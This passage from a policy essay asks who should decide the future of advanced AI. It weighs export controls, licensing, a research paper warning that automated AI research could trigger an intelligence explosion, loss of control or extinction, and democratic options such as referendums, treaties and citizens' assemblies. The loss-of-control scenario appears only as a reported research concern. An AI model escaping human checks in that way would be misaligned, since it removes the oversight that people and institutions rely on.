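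In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Critics of the claim that companies are in charge can cite this order as evidence that the state has power over the company. But most of the people who lost access could not vote for the government that issued the order.

Limits could also strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of it on the licence, while a company with revenue of $10 million would need twice that revenue. Regulators could reduce this problem by charging according to size or by exempting small systems, though small systems are often the best at spreading.

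Governments might also become too strong. In September, 22 researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, published a paper on what could happen if AI took over AI research. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that they think AI could, within two years, automate most projects that now take people months, and that the worst outcome of losing control would be human extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist and Clark also co-wrote the paper.

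GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* raises a concern about power that is as relevant here as its concern about extinction. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, according to its summary, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. A small lead might then become a decisive one, and whoever held it could escape the checks that other companies, courts and countries normally provide. The paper recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies, prepare a speed limit on AI progress, and develop ways to verify international agreements. It also calls for citizens to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, which matters because the auditors would report to a government that might want the decisive lead for itself.

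### Whether autonomous AI is inevitable

All of this assumes there is a choice to make, which Sutton and others who believe succession is inevitable deny. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Karpf also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he and Amodei disagree about who should choose.

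People who think AI's advance is inevitable can point to biological weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. Despite this, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. But the case also shows that a country can sometimes stop alone without losing much, since the United States still had nuclear weapons.

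People who believe that building such machines is a political choice prefer to cite nuclear weapons as their example. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine countries have them today, although many others could have built them. Treaties, inspections and American promises to defend allies helped limit their spread. These measures did not eliminate nuclear weapons, however, and preventing a machine that copies itself may require stopping every builder rather than most of them.

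The Manhattan Project shows why governments that justify speed by pointing to a rival should check from time to time how fast the rival is moving. Many of its scientists joined this American effort to build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned. The rest carried on because by then there were other reasons to continue.

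Both sides choose convenient examples. People easily forget the inventions they decided against, because nobody uses them, so technology looks more unstoppable than it is. But restraint has mostly succeeded where little money was at stake, as with mirror bacteria, and far more is at stake with AI. Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on scarce equipment, at least for training the largest models, but a finished model fits on a hard drive.

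Even if autonomous general AI is inevitable, people may still be able to decide whether it arrives in 2028 or 2058, and what safeguards exist by then. In 1974, for example, biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species, then resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. The pause didn't stop genetic engineering, and most of its supporters had never meant it to.

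### Who gets a say

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good.

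The proposal takes the decision away from a few executives, but elected governments represent only some of the people affected. Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, though the African Union has one for its members, and some G20 governments are not elected. The AP-NORC poll measured the opinions of American adults, who make up about 3 percent of the world's people. Future people have no vote, and at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born in the next 60 years or slightly more as are alive now.

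Other species have no vote either, and Burnham's compact has no guardrail specifically for them. An AI that "does what we want" could drain a marsh if its users wanted it drained.

Some countries have appointed people to speak for those who can't. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who opposed a motorway across the wetlands near Newport but could only advise the government. The government cancelled the road in 2019, citing its cost and the damage to nature. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights that courts can enforce, and in 2021 its highest court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. Such arrangements still depend on people to say what nature needs, and guardians might disagree about a solar farm that would shade a meadow but replace a coal mine.

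There are several ways to bring more people into the decision:

| Method | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National vote | Voters in one country | The result is hard for politicians to ignore | It stops at the border |
| Treaty | Governments that sign | It can bind rivals at the same time | It is slow, and governments can leave |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Members have time to hear evidence and change their minds | It can usually only advise |

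A national vote can stop a technology even after a company has paid for it. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 against starting a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. But they had no vote when Czech engineers later started a nuclear station at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. Voters in a country that banned autonomous AI would likewise have no say over AI built abroad, and software crosses borders more easily than electricity.

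A treaty deals with this problem best if it penalizes countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and every UN member eventually joined. An AI treaty could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way. However, diplomats negotiate treaties largely in private, so a treaty might move the decision from a few companies to a few governments without giving the public much more influence.

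Citizens' assemblies suit questions that mix facts and values, such as how much delay in curing diseases people would accept for a lower risk of catastrophe. Their members can spend weekends questioning experts such as Müller and Boudry, which a voter with little time cannot do. But an assembly of 100 people may leave out small groups, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result.

Countries can combine these methods. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The world as a whole has no such process. In 2021 organisers of a Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to advise the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but the governments there were free to ignore them.
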